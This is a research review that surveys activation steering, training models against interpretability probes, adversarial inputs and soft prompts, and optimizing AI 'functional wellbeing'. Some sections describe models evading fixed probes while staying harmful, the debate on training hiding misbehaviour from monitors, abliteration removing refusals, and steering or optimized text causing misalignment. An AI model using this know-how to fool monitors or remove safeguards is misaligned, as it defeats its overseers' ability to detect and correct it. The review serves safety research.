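| Hallucination | 7 billion | 2.82 | 0.29 |
| Refusal | 13 billion | 3.76 | 0.10 |
| Refusal | 7 billion | 2.80 | −0.36 |
| Sycophancy | 13 billion | −0.66 | 0.49 |
| Sycophancy | 7 billion | −0.29 | 1.74 |

The multiple-choice and free-text measures use different scales and steering strengths, so we can compare the direction of the changes but not calculate a transfer ratio. For refusal, steering produced a large gain in multiple choice but no clear change in free text. For sycophancy, someone who relied on multiple choice would have discarded a vector that worked in the smaller model's free-text replies.

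A preference for one answer letter cannot explain the refusal result, because the hallucination and refusal vectors kept between 94% and 110% of their multiple-choice effect when Gao and colleagues swapped A and B. A vector can therefore shift a model toward answers with the intended meaning on different multiple-choice tests and still fail to change what the model writes.

Raj found a similar gap in four models, three of them newer than Llama 2. For seven behaviors, Raj used one set of questions to choose the layer and strength, while limiting the loss of accuracy on three general benchmarks, and then tested the vectors on new questions. Across 109 combinations of vector and strength, steering raised the probability of the desired answer by 12.5 percentage points on the first set and 12.4 on the new questions, so the vectors did not overfit to the first set.

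Raj then tested three of the behaviors in free text, using 24 prompts for each, and a language model graded the replies from 0 to 4.

| Behavior | Steered toward less | No steering | Steered toward more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions. Hallucination rose whichever way Raj steered, although the same vectors had mostly worked on TruthfulQA, a different set of questions that Raj also scored as a choice between two answers. *Sweep Less, Steer More* points out that strong steering often produces degenerate text, which a grader can mistake for hallucination. This might explain the increase, but Raj did not check the grades against human ones. Raj also removed 12 of 288 sets of replies because the model did not stop writing in at least one of them,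 a failure that cannot be detected by scoring a choice between two answers.

### What steering does inside the model

Steering could work by putting the model into the state it normally reaches when it shows the behavior. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tested this idea with function vectors. Researchers build a function vector by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads while a model performs a task from examples. In one case, Llama saw ten English words with their Spanish translations and then a new word to translate. A second version of each prompt shuffled the translations to conceal the task, and the vector was meant to restore the task.

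Shih and colleagues compared three changes at the last token of the shuffled prompt: copying in the activation from the correct prompt at one layer, adding the function vector at its usual strength, and adding it at the size of the natural difference between the two prompts. The table shows how much each change favored the right answer, as a share of the gain from copying in the correct prompt's activations at that layer and every later one.

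| Change at one layer | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the correct activation | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Add the function vector at natural size | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Add the function vector at usual strength | 54% | 82% |

The effective vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama, so they evidently did not work by recreating the correct activation at that layer. How they did work is less clear. The information the model normally uses could be spread over several layers, and Shih and colleagues had picked one layer and task per model because steering worked well there.

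Other vectors of the same length had little or no positive effect in Llama, but in Qwen a vector for a different task worked at least as well as the right one. Shih and colleagues also gave the answers arbitrary labels and then swapped them. Unsteered models usually followed the swap, but the effect of steering did not reverse. As on NormBank, part of the effect was tied to particular output words.

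*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that a steered activation almost surely matches no activation that any prompt could produce. Prompts form a countable set, so adding even a tiny random vector would almost surely have the same result. The proof is therefore little help in judging how abnormal steering is, and the lengths that Shih and colleagues measured are more informative. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) learns a separate steering strength for each token, aiming to stay closer to natural activations by imitating the effect of a prompt that asks for the behavior.

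Some edits change a state that the model then uses. Shih and colleagues trained models to track a state through a series of moves and write it down after each one. They altered the activation behind one written state without changing the text. In two versions of the task, the models applied the next move to the altered state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for control edits. When the researchers changed the next move, the result changed accordingly, which a push toward one particular answer could not have caused.

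### Optimizing directly for correct answers

Optimizing a steering vector for the desired result might avoid the wrong features that averaging can pick up. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) tried this in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* with ChainSearch, an arithmetic puzzle in which a model combines up to six numbers to reach a target. The model writes out each step, returns to an earlier state when it abandons an attempt, and ends with a complete expression. They trained a small model with 3 million weights that solved 71% of the puzzles.

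By the end of an attempt, a probe on the model's activations could rank a successful attempt above a failed one about 94% of the time. Nwadike and colleagues then built steering vectors in three ways: from probes, from average differences between correct and incorrect attempts, and by gradient descent on the probability of a correct final expression.

None of these vectors reliably improved the answers. In the tests on attention heads, the best optimized vector corrected 5 answers out of 256 and spoiled 3, which could easily be chance. The best averaged vector corrected 5 and spoiled 4. These samples are too small to rule out a modest benefit, but applying the vectors more often mainly spoiled more answers. The vectors did change how long the model wrote and how often it backtracked.

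Training kept the steps before the answer fixed and optimized the vector only on the tokens of the final expression, but in the test the steered model had to find new steps. If the model's original attempt had failed, the vector was optimized to make a correct expression more likely after steps that had probably not led to one. A vector could do this without improving the model's search for steps.

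### When one example is enough

Other optimized vectors generalize surprisingly well. In *One-shot Optimized Steering Vectors Mediate Safety-relevant Behaviors in LLMs*, Dunefsky and Cohan optimized each vector on a single example and found that the vectors could change behavior on other inputs in several models. In one model, adding the vectors produced harmful behavior and subtracting them suppressed it.

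In the blog post *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, Dunefsky optimized four vectors, each to make a coding model produce one piece of harmful code. The vectors also changed the model's answers to unrelated questions. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the unsteered model never mentioned surveillance in 100 replies. With the four vectors, it mentioned surveillance in 2, 27, 18 and 10 replies respectively. Dunefsky applied another vector alongside each of these, but that vector alone produced no mentions of surveillance and far less misalignment overall.

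The cosines between the four vectors ranged from 0.22 to 0.37, well above the near-zero value expected by chance but far from identical directions. The vectors could still share a component that causes the broad effect, just as a component with 15.4% of the squared length accounted for nearly all of the index effect on NormBank. But the low cosines are equally compatible with the vectors producing harmful answers through several different mechanisms.

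The broad effect also depended on the vector's strength. On the question about ruling the world, one vector produced generally malicious replies at moderate strength, but mainly code and talk of hacking at high strength. Dunefsky tentatively suggests that a weak vector adds only what makes sense in the new context, while a strong one overrides the context. Findings for other vectors differ on how far the effects of narrow training spread, although Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, also found broad effects from averaged vectors.

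### What might separate the successes from the failures

The amount of training data does not seem to determine whether a vector captures the intended meaning or only the answer format. *Beyond Owls* (2026) optimized a vector on 48,000 examples of a task with four whole numbers as input. The vector worked on new numbers but failed on altered inputs, such as the same numbers spelled out as words. A comment on Dunefsky's post suggests that a vector generalizes because it is too simple to memorize its training example. But the vector in *Beyond Owls* had only 2,048 parameters, so simplicity is not enough to make a vector generalize either.

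A more promising explanation is that a fixed vector can supply only what the training examples have in common. In a quiz with fixed labels, the common features include the answer letter, which means nothing in another format. In harmful code, the common feature may be a general tendency that the model can already express in many ways. In ChainSearch, the correct steps differ from puzzle to puzzle, so no single vector can supply them. This explanation would also fit the finding that balanced labels help, since the examples then have mainly the meaning in common.

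The refusal vectors are a problem for this account because refusing is a general tendency that chat models already have. These vectors still steered the model toward the refusing answer when the letters changed, yet they did not increase refusals in free text. The studies also define success differently, which may exaggerate the contrast between them. Dunefsky's vectors only had to make some replies worse, which a model can do in many ways, while the ChainSearch vectors had to produce exact solutions.

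The NormBank experiments provide the strongest evidence because Gao and colleagues varied the labels, the recording position and the depth separately in the same models. The other comparisons mix different models, tasks and methods. A cleaner test would be to optimize two vectors on the same questions at the same layer of one model, one for the letter of the answer and one for the answer as a full sentence, and then measure each vector's effect on both answer formats.

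## Training or steering with a probe

A probe measures a property directly from a model's activations, so its score doesn't depend on answer letters. This makes probes attractive as training targets, especially for properties such as honesty that are hard to judge from text. But a model can improve its probe score without changing what it writes. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that this happens when the probe stays fixed, and that refitting the probe after every training step largely prevents it.

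### Why a good detector can be a poor target

A linear probe gives an activation h the score

z(h) = w · h + b

and detects the property, say harmfulness, when z is above zero. Researchers choose w and b so that this boundary separates labeled examples in one version of a model. Suppose harmful replies score +2 on average and harmless ones −2. If training shifts every activation by the same vector, so that all scores fall by 3, the averages become −1 and −5. The probe now misses most harmful replies, but the two groups are as far apart as before. If later layers compensate for the shift, the model can write exactly what it wrote before. In the linear model, gradient descent on a single readout moves activations along w, so we should expect a shift like this.

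AUROC, a common measure of probe quality, does not detect the problem. It is the chance that a random harmful example scores higher than a random harmless one. Because it depends only on the ranking, a probe can have an AUROC near 1 and detect nothing at its original cutoff. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes such a case after reinforcement learning. Before training, a probe separated problems with derivable answers from the rest with 99% accuracy, giving the derivable ones positive scores. After ten of the training runs, derivable problems averaged +22 to +27, but underivable problems also had positive averages, from +2 to +13. The probe's AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.99.

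Probes can also become outdated even when nobody trains against them. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a fixed probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714 while the model learned to code. A probe refitted during that training fell only to 0.792, so refitting recovered about half of the drop.

### Fixed and refitted probes

The probe-training experiments began with two models that comply with harmful requests: Mistral 7B, which has no built-in moderation, and Llama 3 8B after abliteration, an edit that removes the direction responsible for refusals. The training data for the first probe was 750 harmful and 750 harmless replies from an existing dataset, and each token had the label of its whole reply.

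At each training step, the current model writes replies to eight harmful and eight harmless requests, and the probe scores the activation at every token of those replies. The researchers then update a small set of added weights to reduce

L = average over tokens t of [sum over k of max(0, 1 + z_k(h_t))] + β KL(p_base ‖ p_θ)

The sum covers all the probes, either one or sixteen. With one probe, a token that scores +2 adds 3 to the sum and a token at −0.5 adds 0.5. A token at −1 or below is past the boundary by a margin of at least 1 and adds nothing, so lowering its score further doesn't reduce the loss. The second term penalizes drift in the model's next-token probabilities, p_θ, from the original model's, p_base, on answers to ordinary requests. The weight β was 4 for Llama and 16 for Mistral.

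After each update, the researchers either left the probe fixed or refitted it on the current model's activations for the same 1,500 labeled replies. A uniform shift in activations doesn't help the model against a refitted probe, because the labeled replies shift too and the probe's boundary moves with them. The model has to either make its own replies resemble the harmless examples more than the harmful ones, or make the two kinds of text hard to tell apart in its activations, which would also make the model harder to monitor.

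With fixed probes, the probe loss fell to zero, but harmfulness on 100 test requests stayed above 0.40 for every model and type of probe. The harmfulness score, StrongREJECT, runs from 0 to 1 and comes from a language model that judges how much a reply helps with a harmful request. The table shows the scores on 40 new requests. The sixteen-probe version uses nonlinear features of the activations and counts a token as harmful if any probe detects harm.

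| Training | Mistral | Abliterated Llama |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| One probe, fixed | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| One probe, refitted | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| One probe, replaced by a new one at each step | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Sixteen probes, fixed | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Sixteen probes, refitted | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Sixteen probes, replaced by new ones at each step | 0.05 | 0.22 |

Training against fixed probes reduced the probe loss to zero but reduced harmfulness by only 8% to 30%. As in the example above, the activations for harmful and harmless replies crossed the probe's boundary together. Probes that were refitted during training rotated by up to about 90 degrees, so the last could point in a direction unrelated to the first.

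The researchers reported the training step with the lowest harmfulness on the 100 test requests, among steps that kept at least 95% of the model's general abilities. The harmfulness score is therefore not strictly held out. But the fixed-probe runs had the same advantage, and choosing among 50 steps could hardly explain a difference as large as the one between 0.61 and 0.06 on new requests.

To improve honesty, the researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a model that reasons before answering, against probes fitted on examples of honest answers and lies told on instruction. They tested it on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts the answer it gives when asked plainly. The share of honest answers rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe, 0.70 with sixteen nonlinear probes and 0.75 with a set of linear probes. When told to prove that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed,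 the original model invented whistleblowers, while the trained one objected that the fossil evidence was overwhelming.

The honesty results are less reliable than the harmfulness results. The researchers report no comparison with fixed probes. They also chose the training step by its score on the same 100 MASK prompts, which probably inflates the gains somewhat. With 100 prompts, the standard error of each score is about 5 points, so the order of the three versions is uncertain.

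### What the objective left open

The models trained on refitted probes became much less harmful, but they explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, Llama said that a "bomb" is an exceptionally delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other replies appeared to comply but contained nothing usable. Many, particularly from Mistral, were disrupted text. A request for a strategy for posting fake Amazon reviews produced one introductory sentence and then the numbers from 1 to 61.

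The probe loss is zero everywhere beyond the margin, so a clear refusal, a recipe and a list of numbers can all have zero loss. The drift penalty covered only ordinary requests, so it did little to keep replies to harmful requests coherent. The harmfulness score doesn't reveal the problem, because a list of numbers is harmless. Refusing may also have been hard for these models to learn from a probe alone, since one had lost the behavior and the other had little of it to begin with.

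The replies stayed coherent in the honesty experiment, possibly because Qwen could already state the truth when asked plainly, so honest answers were an easy way to satisfy the probes. However, the two experiments also differed in the model, the layers and the text used for the drift penalty.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes another way for a model to reach a low probe loss. Training through the probe lengthened activations until some tokens passed a threshold beyond which the training ignored them. The paper also reports scoring the model's text with a frozen copy of the original model, so that the trained model could not alter the activations that determined its reward. This kept the activations of one model, Llama, close to their original length. But after extended training, the replies became long moralizing passages or repeated refusals,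 which also score as harmless because the probe does not measure whether a reply is good.

The new behavior was also fragile. Fine-tuning on 400 ordinary conversations with no harmful content raised the harmfulness of the Llama model trained on sixteen refitted probes from 0.09 to 0.83, while the standard safety-trained Llama barely changed, from 0.11 to 0.12. Abliteration, which removes refusals, raised the standard model's harmfulness from 0.09 to 0.76 but changed that of the refitted-probe models by at most 0.07. This small change is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because the refitted-probe models hardly refused to begin with.

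### Whether a new probe still works

If training against a probe made harmful and harmless text indistinguishable inside the model, a new probe would fail too. New linear probes fitted to the models trained against refitted probes had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 in the original models, and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, compared with 0.99. The largest drop on other datasets was 0.06.

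New probes worked about as well on the models trained against fixed probes, even though those models were still harmful. A high AUROC after training therefore shows that a property is still detectable, but doesn't establish that behavior has improved. The main test also used replies from existing datasets, so it mostly shows that the model still distinguishes harmful from harmless text it reads. A probe might do worse on harmful replies the trained model writes.

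Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tested whether training against several different probes helps. They used the small model Gemma 3 1B and trained each probe on a different set of 500 replies to toxic comments. In one method, the probe only chooses training examples. The model writes five replies to each comment, the probe picks the least and most toxic, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to favor the least toxic reply over the most toxic one. For comparison, they also used a text classifier instead of a probe to pick the replies. Before training, the model gave toxic replies to 23% of test comments.

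| What chose the replies | Toxic replies | AUROC of held-out probes | AUROC of retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Choosing replies with probes preserved detectability better than choosing them with the classifier. Wehner and Fritz suggest that the model has to keep the features that distinguish the preferred replies from the rejected ones. But they ran each condition once and tested it on 100 comments, so the differences in toxicity are within the noise. They also could not tell whether the model had stopped representing toxic content or only stopped writing it.

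Their second method trains the model to predict toxic comments while a fixed probe penalizes toxicity:

L = L_LM + λ p_probe(h)

Here L_LM is the ordinary loss for predicting text, and p_probe is the probe's estimate of the probability that the activations are toxic. Without the penalty, the share of toxic replies rose from 22% to 38%. With the penalty, it rose to 35%, whether Wehner and Fritz used one probe or ten. Retrained probes detected toxicity with an AUROC of 0.957 to 0.973, so training had not hidden it from linear probes.

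The average cosine between the ten probes was only 0.25. In the linear model, training on one such probe would move a held-out probe 0.25 times as far as the trained one, and training on ten would move it 0.77 times as far. Yet the number of toxic replies was no lower with ten probes. The probes may have been less diverse than their cosines suggest, since they shared a layer, a type of data and labels from a single classifier. Or the penalty may have been too weak to change the text much with any number of probes.

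### Steering along a readable direction

Researchers can also use a probe's direction as a steering vector. Sadeghi and Becker found that the best probe directions usually steer less well than differences between average activations, but a probe direction can still change generated text substantially.

In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models write long stories and a second language model divide them into events. They trained a probe to predict, at the end of one event, whether the next would be social, that is, whether it would change a relationship between characters. They then added the probe's direction at every step while OLMo, a model with 32 billion weights, wrote 100 new stories in each condition.

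Adding that direction at 16 times the activations' natural standard deviation along it raised the share of social events by 17 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24 points. At twice the strength, the changes were +26 and −33 points. A random direction of the same length lowered the share, so general disruption cannot explain the increase. But steering also changed the other types of event, and at the higher strength 7 of the 100 stories steered toward social events contained no events.

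The same method failed in Gemma 4, although Gemma's activations predicted upcoming events even better than OLMo's. At high strengths, both directions reduced the share of social events, and much of the text degenerated. Jung and colleagues chose OLMo for the main experiment after a pilot in which steering worked in OLMo but not in Gemma. The results therefore show that a probe direction can control text, but they don't show how often this works.

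*Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) reports a case in which a property could be read from a model's activations but steering had no clear effect. People take different risks depending on whether an earlier gain or loss is still on paper or has been settled, which economists call the realization effect. Instead of training a probe, Walsh and Barkett computed the average difference between Gemma 3 4B's activations for paper outcomes and for settled ones. This direction also separated the two kinds of outcome on new prompts. They then steered along it while the model chose a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. The median change was zero at every strength, and the mean wager rose by 7 to 15 francs in both steering directions.

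The model may represent whether an outcome is settled but ignore it when choosing a wager. If so, the wager doesn't measure this property, and we should not expect steering to change the wager. This would fit the matched prompts, where differences along the direction barely predicted differences in wagers (a correlation of 0.07). It's also possible that steering failed to alter the representation the model uses. When Walsh and Barkett asked the model to classify outcomes directly, steering raised the share of "realized" answers only from 14% to 20%, and accuracy was near chance even without steering.

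In *Psychological Concept Neurons*, Harada and Hamada (2026) compared how similar edits affect a probe and generated text. They had Llama 3 8B name the trait, such as extraversion, described by each of 60 statements from a personality questionnaire. They identified neurons that respond selectively to each trait, then set the neurons for a chosen trait to high values and those for the correct trait to low ones.

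Editing layer 16 alone shifted the probe's prediction to the chosen trait more than 80% of the time for some traits, but almost never changed the trait the model named. Editing neurons throughout the model changed the named trait up to about 50% of the time, though the model often switched to extraversion when the target was a different trait. The one-layer edit's effect was almost entirely limited to the probe, which measured activations at the edited layer, while the model's answer also depended on all the later layers. The percentages are rough because they come from only 60 statements, but the gap between the probe's results and the model's answers is large.

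### The dispute over training on internals

In March 2025, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called training against interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* presents the objection that a model may learn to evade the tools without behaving any better, leaving its developers without a way to notice. The first concern was justified in the fixed-probe experiments, but the second did not come true in those experiments because new probes still worked.

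The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda defended studying such methods in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training* (2026). The post responds partly to criticism of Goodfire, a company whose *Intentional design* proposes using interpretability to control what models learn from their training data. Nanda argues that all training optimizes some proxy for good behavior, and that only experiments can show whether internal proxies are worse than others. Internal proxies might also capture things that text cannot, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew someone was watching.

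A commenter on the post replied that the main concern is keeping a detector that training has not touched. Developers who train on behavior can still check the model's written reasoning and its activations, but those who train on activations have no deeper level to check. Nanda answered that there are many ways to examine model internals, so nonlinear probes or probes for other concepts might still work when one linear probe fails. In the linear model, this helps only if the remaining detectors don't share the flaws of the trained one. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* similarly recommends keeping some measures that are uncorrelated with those used in training.

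Nanda worried more about refitted probes than fixed ones. Researchers can replace a fixed probe after training, but repeated refitting might teach a model to have no representations that probes can easily read. The evidence so far is mostly against this, since refitting improved behavior and left harmfulness and dishonesty detectable. But those runs lasted at most 50 steps, and Nanda predicts that refitting will eventually make probes fail. In one small sign of this, harmfulness became harder to detect in some later layers when the researchers replaced the probe with a new one at every step.

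How training uses the probe may matter as much as whether training refits the probe. If gradients pass through the probe, training directly pressures the model to change its activations. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* explains that if the probe's score serves only as a reward, training makes some replies more likely than others but exerts no direct pressure to give the same reply with different activations. A model can still learn to write text that evades the probe. The post argues that this is more likely when honest behavior cannot earn a high reward, as in an experiment that explicitly rewarded models for harmful replies the probe missed.

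Nanda makes the related point that gradient descent tends to find the easiest solution, so a probe only needs to be harder to fool than the desired behavior is to learn. This would fit the coherent honesty results, where the model could already answer truthfully.

Part of the disagreement is about what developers will do with such methods. The commenter expected AI companies to adopt any useful technique unless someone had already shown that it hides bad behavior from monitors. Nanda thought other researchers could easily run the necessary tests and saw this as another reason to do the research.

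## Optimizing soft prompts and adversarial inputs

Researchers can also optimize a model's input instead of editing its weights or activations. The best-known result is the adversarial example, an input with a small optimized change that makes a model give a wrong output. A network that correctly labels a photograph as a cat may label it as a truck after changes to the pixels that people can't see. The network's label and a person's judgment agree on most ordinary photographs, but optimization can change the label without changing the person's judgment.

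### How tiny changes flip a label

A linear classifier shows how this can happen. It multiplies each pixel value x_i by a weight w_i and adds up the results. If no value may change by more than ε, the most effective change adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative:

shift in score = ε(|w_1| + |w_2| + … + |w_n|)

A 32-by-32-pixel color image has 3,072 values. If every weight has a size of 0.1 and each value, on a scale from 0 to 1, may change by 0.01, the optimized change moves the score by 3.1, although no single pixel looks different. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 0.06, so the optimized change is roughly 55 times as effective.

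*AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026) gives a short history of adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues demonstrated them in 2013, and a year later Goodfellow and colleagues attributed them to many tiny changes in the input adding up. On that view, adversarial examples exploit a flaw in how networks respond to their inputs. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that networks instead use patterns that people can't see but that help predict the label. They altered pictures so that a network misclassified them, labeled each picture with the network's wrong answer, and trained a new network on them. The new network could classify ordinary photographs, so the alterations must have carried real information about the classes, even though the training labels looked wrong to people.

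If Ilyas and colleagues are right, a network's label and a person's judgment depend on different evidence, and ordinary photographs contain both kinds. This would explain why an adversarial image often fools networks other than the one it was optimized for, since other networks can learn the same patterns from similar data. But networks with similar training could also share flaws, so this transfer does not settle the dispute.

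### Changing the image or changing an inner layer

Gupta and colleagues tested when optimized changes carry over from one network to another. They trained ten ResNet18 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The networks differed only in their random seed, and each labeled about 95% of images correctly. They then took 20 images from one class and looked for a single change that would make a network assign them to another chosen class.

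One version added the change to the pixels, and the others added it to the activations at layer 1, 5, 7 or 9. Each change was optimized against one, three, five or seven networks and then tested on other networks.

Changes to the image worked about as well on new networks as on the ones they were optimized for, or slightly less well. Changes to an inner layer worked on the original networks but mostly failed on new ones. Some changes at layer 1 partly carried over, perhaps because the networks' representations differ less that early. Allowing larger changes made them more effective on the original networks, but neither that nor optimizing against more networks helped them carry over to new ones.

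The limit on the change to any one value ranged from 0.25 to 1. People could probably see the larger changes to the images, so these experiments test whether networks agree with each other and provide little evidence about the gap between networks and people. Soft prompts optimized on one language model were overwhelmingly ineffective on others.

### Why another model is not another readout

An internal change that fails on a second network does so for a different reason than a steering vector that moves a quiz score but leaves free text unchanged, though the two failures look similar. Training from a different random seed can give the same roles to different units, so the fortieth number in one network's layer 5 has no particular connection to the fortieth number in another's. Adding the same vector to both networks therefore makes two unrelated changes. The rotation theorem describes this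 situation, which doesn't arise between readouts of a single model.

A steering vector that makes a model uncertain and one that only makes it prefer the letter B would probably both fail in an independently trained model. Developers therefore can't tell from that failure whether a vector changed the model's uncertainty or only affected a particular readout.

Success in another model can't do so either. Networks trained on the same photographs and labels can share flaws or respond to the same patterns that people can't see. If an adversarial image of a cat makes ten such networks classify it as a truck, it has changed ten versions of the same readout, and a person still sees a cat. Testing an eleventh network would add as little as the seventeenth quiz did in the linear model.

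Some of the findings do apply to readouts of one model. Two networks that are each right on 95% of images must both be right on at least 90% of them, yet they responded very differently to the same internal change. As in the linear model, agreement on ordinary inputs poorly predicts agreement after an intervention. A larger change did not make up for the lack of overlap between networks, and there is no reason to expect that it would between readouts.

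The result with seven networks is less likely to apply because it matches the linear model's prediction for a cosine of zero, and two readouts of the same behavior in one model usually overlap somewhat.

### Soft prompts whose words mislead

A soft prompt resembles an optimized image because gradient descent can adjust its numbers freely. To find out what a soft prompt "means", researchers sometimes replace each of its vectors with the nearest token. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues showed in *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) that the resulting words can be thoroughly misleading. They optimized soft prompts to perform a task while staying close to a text of the researchers' choosing:

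L = task loss + γ × distance between the soft prompt and the chosen text

The chosen text could be unrelated to the task or even describe a contradictory one, and the prompts still performed within 2% of the best soft prompt of the same length. For example, the words nearest to a prompt for sorting film reviews into positive and negative could describe a different task. The effect was stronger in larger models.

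The explanation is much the same as for adversarial images. Every vector closer to the token "cat" than to any other token decodes as "cat". That region has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and a vector can move a long way inside it and still decode as "cat", but the model responds to the vector's exact position. This would also explain why an ordinary soft prompt stops performing its task when its vectors are replaced with their nearest words.

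The nearest words describe the prompt and do not measure the model's behavior, so the mismatch is not a readout-specific artifact. It does show that the nearest words can't be relied on to predict how the model will behave. If a soft prompt raises the quiz score in the bridge example and its nearest words are "say when you are unsure", those words are no evidence that the model will express doubt in conversation.

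For some purposes, the trained readout is enough. Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, uses soft prompts to measure how close a model is to a given behavior. The distance is the smallest number of vectors n that brings the loss L down to a threshold T:

C = min { n : L(n) ≤ T }

In a model with 410 million weights, a soft prompt of one vector cut the loss for repeating a single token from 19.8 to 0.158, and four vectors cut it to 0.0003. Repeating a string of nine tokens required more vectors. One cut the loss from 15.5 to 2.82, and 64 cut it to 0.0023. No soft prompt improved the model's predictions on the kind of text it was trained on, where the loss was 2.64 without a prompt and 2.66 with a prompt of any length.

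Nordby asks whether some input can get a certain output from unchanged weights. A low loss on new examples mostly answers this, but the loss is computed with teacher forcing, so it is still worth checking that the model also produces the behavior when it generates text freely. A low loss also doesn't show that the model has come to believe or prefer anything.

Optimized inputs can also have effects well beyond the output they were optimized to produce. Gupta and colleagues optimized text to override the safety training of models that accept both images and text. Some of the successful texts led to harmful replies unlike those used in the optimization, so the texts had evidently done more than make one wording likely.

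### Optimizing for "functional wellbeing"

The clearest case of several measures moving together comes from the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026). The paper presents text, images and soft prompts optimized to raise a model's "functional wellbeing". This term refers to behavior that would indicate good or bad welfare in a being with clear moral status. The paper does not claim that current models are conscious.

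The trained readout was a forced choice. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, reproduces the question used for conversations. The model reads two conversations, formatted as if it had taken part in both, and then answers "A" or "B" to "Which one of these experiences made you more happy / less sad?" From many such choices, the researchers estimate an average score μ for each experience and a spread σ, which reflects how variable the model's preference is. In the standard form of this method, the probability of choosing A is

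Pr(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A scores one point higher than B and both have a spread of 0.7, the model should choose A about 84% of the time.

The researchers then searched for inputs with the highest possible scores, which they call euphorics. For images, they started from random noise and adjusted the pixels by gradient descent. Gioino (2026), in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*, quotes Richard Ren, one of the researchers, as saying that the preference between A and B was the only thing they optimized. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments*, which is a guide to the study, gives these figures for images:

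| Measure | Starting point | With optimized images |
|---|---|---|
| Preference score, Qwen 2.5 VL 72B (trained) | about −2 | about 4.5 |
| Self-reported happiness, from 1 to 7 | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| Sentiment of open-ended replies | – | up by 0.48 |
| Share of positive experiences in the Center's wellbeing index | 79.3% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the option that leads to these images | 25% (chance) | 61% to 82%, depending on the model |

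Gioino adds that the images made models that could end a conversation less likely to do so. Scores on five standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and instruction following hardly changed, so the images did not simply confuse the models.

We can't calculate a transfer ratio from these figures because the measures use different scales. Self-reported happiness rose by a substantial 1.2 points, about 70% of the room left on the scale. To judge whether that is the right size, we would need to know how much self-reports normally rise with the preference score. Williams reports an average correlation of 0.47 between the two measures across 42 models. The change in both is informative because they are related but far from interchangeable.

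Some held-out measures are more independent of the trained one than others. Like the trained measure, the self-report question asks how happy the experience made the model and takes a single-character answer, so an input that only encouraged cheerful answers could raise both. The wellbeing index is even weaker evidence, because the Center derives it from the same wellbeing measures.

The repeated-choice test is more demanding because models had to learn from experience which option led where. They faced four options that looked alike and led to optimized pleasing images, ordinary pleasing images, ordinary unpleasant images or optimized unpleasant images. After trying each option once, they chose freely, and over 100 rounds they settled mostly on the optimized pleasing images. The sentiment of free text and the decision to end a conversation resemble a choice between A and B even less, and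 both moved in the expected direction. These results are good evidence that optimizing this one readout did more than produce a preference for certain answers.

### What could move the measures together

The Center for AI Safety takes the measures moving together as evidence that they reflect a shared underlying construct. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) also uses convergence between measures as one of its tests for functional welfare. A common cause seems likely, but it could be something other than wellbeing.

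One possible explanation is that the optimization changed what the models recognize in the images. People see colorful noise, but the models described kittens, baby pandas and a smiling woman holding a laughing baby. Their choices, self-reports and writing may then respond as they would to any cheerful picture. If so, the images are unusually coherent adversarial examples, because all the model's readouts change together while people still see noise.

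Cheerful content is probably only part of the explanation. The optimized image overtook the best natural image after about 75 of the 500 optimization steps, and models kept choosing such images over ordinary pleasing ones. It would be useful to compare the optimized images with real photographs of kittens and babies. If self-reports and sentiment rose by a similar amount per point of preference with both kinds of image, the optimized images would look like stronger versions of an ordinary pleasant picture.

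The size of the preference score is also suspect. When models ranked 644 text descriptions together with 30 images, the optimized images ranked above 97% to 100% of the descriptions, including one saying that cancer had been cured. The optimization probably pushed the score beyond the range in which it reflects what the models value, as Goodhart's law would predict, even though other measures rose too. The score can therefore exaggerate the size of a real change.

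Williams also raises the possibility that the model is role-playing. The question about happiness presupposes that the model can be happy, which might prompt it to play a character with feelings. A model playing a contented character would pick the cheerful option, report a high score, write warmly and stay in the conversation. The philosopher Jeff Sebo made a similar point to Gioino. Agreement between these measures can't rule this out, because the role would affect them all. Even if the model is role-playing, researchers can often use the measures to predict its behavior, but not to determine whether it has welfare.

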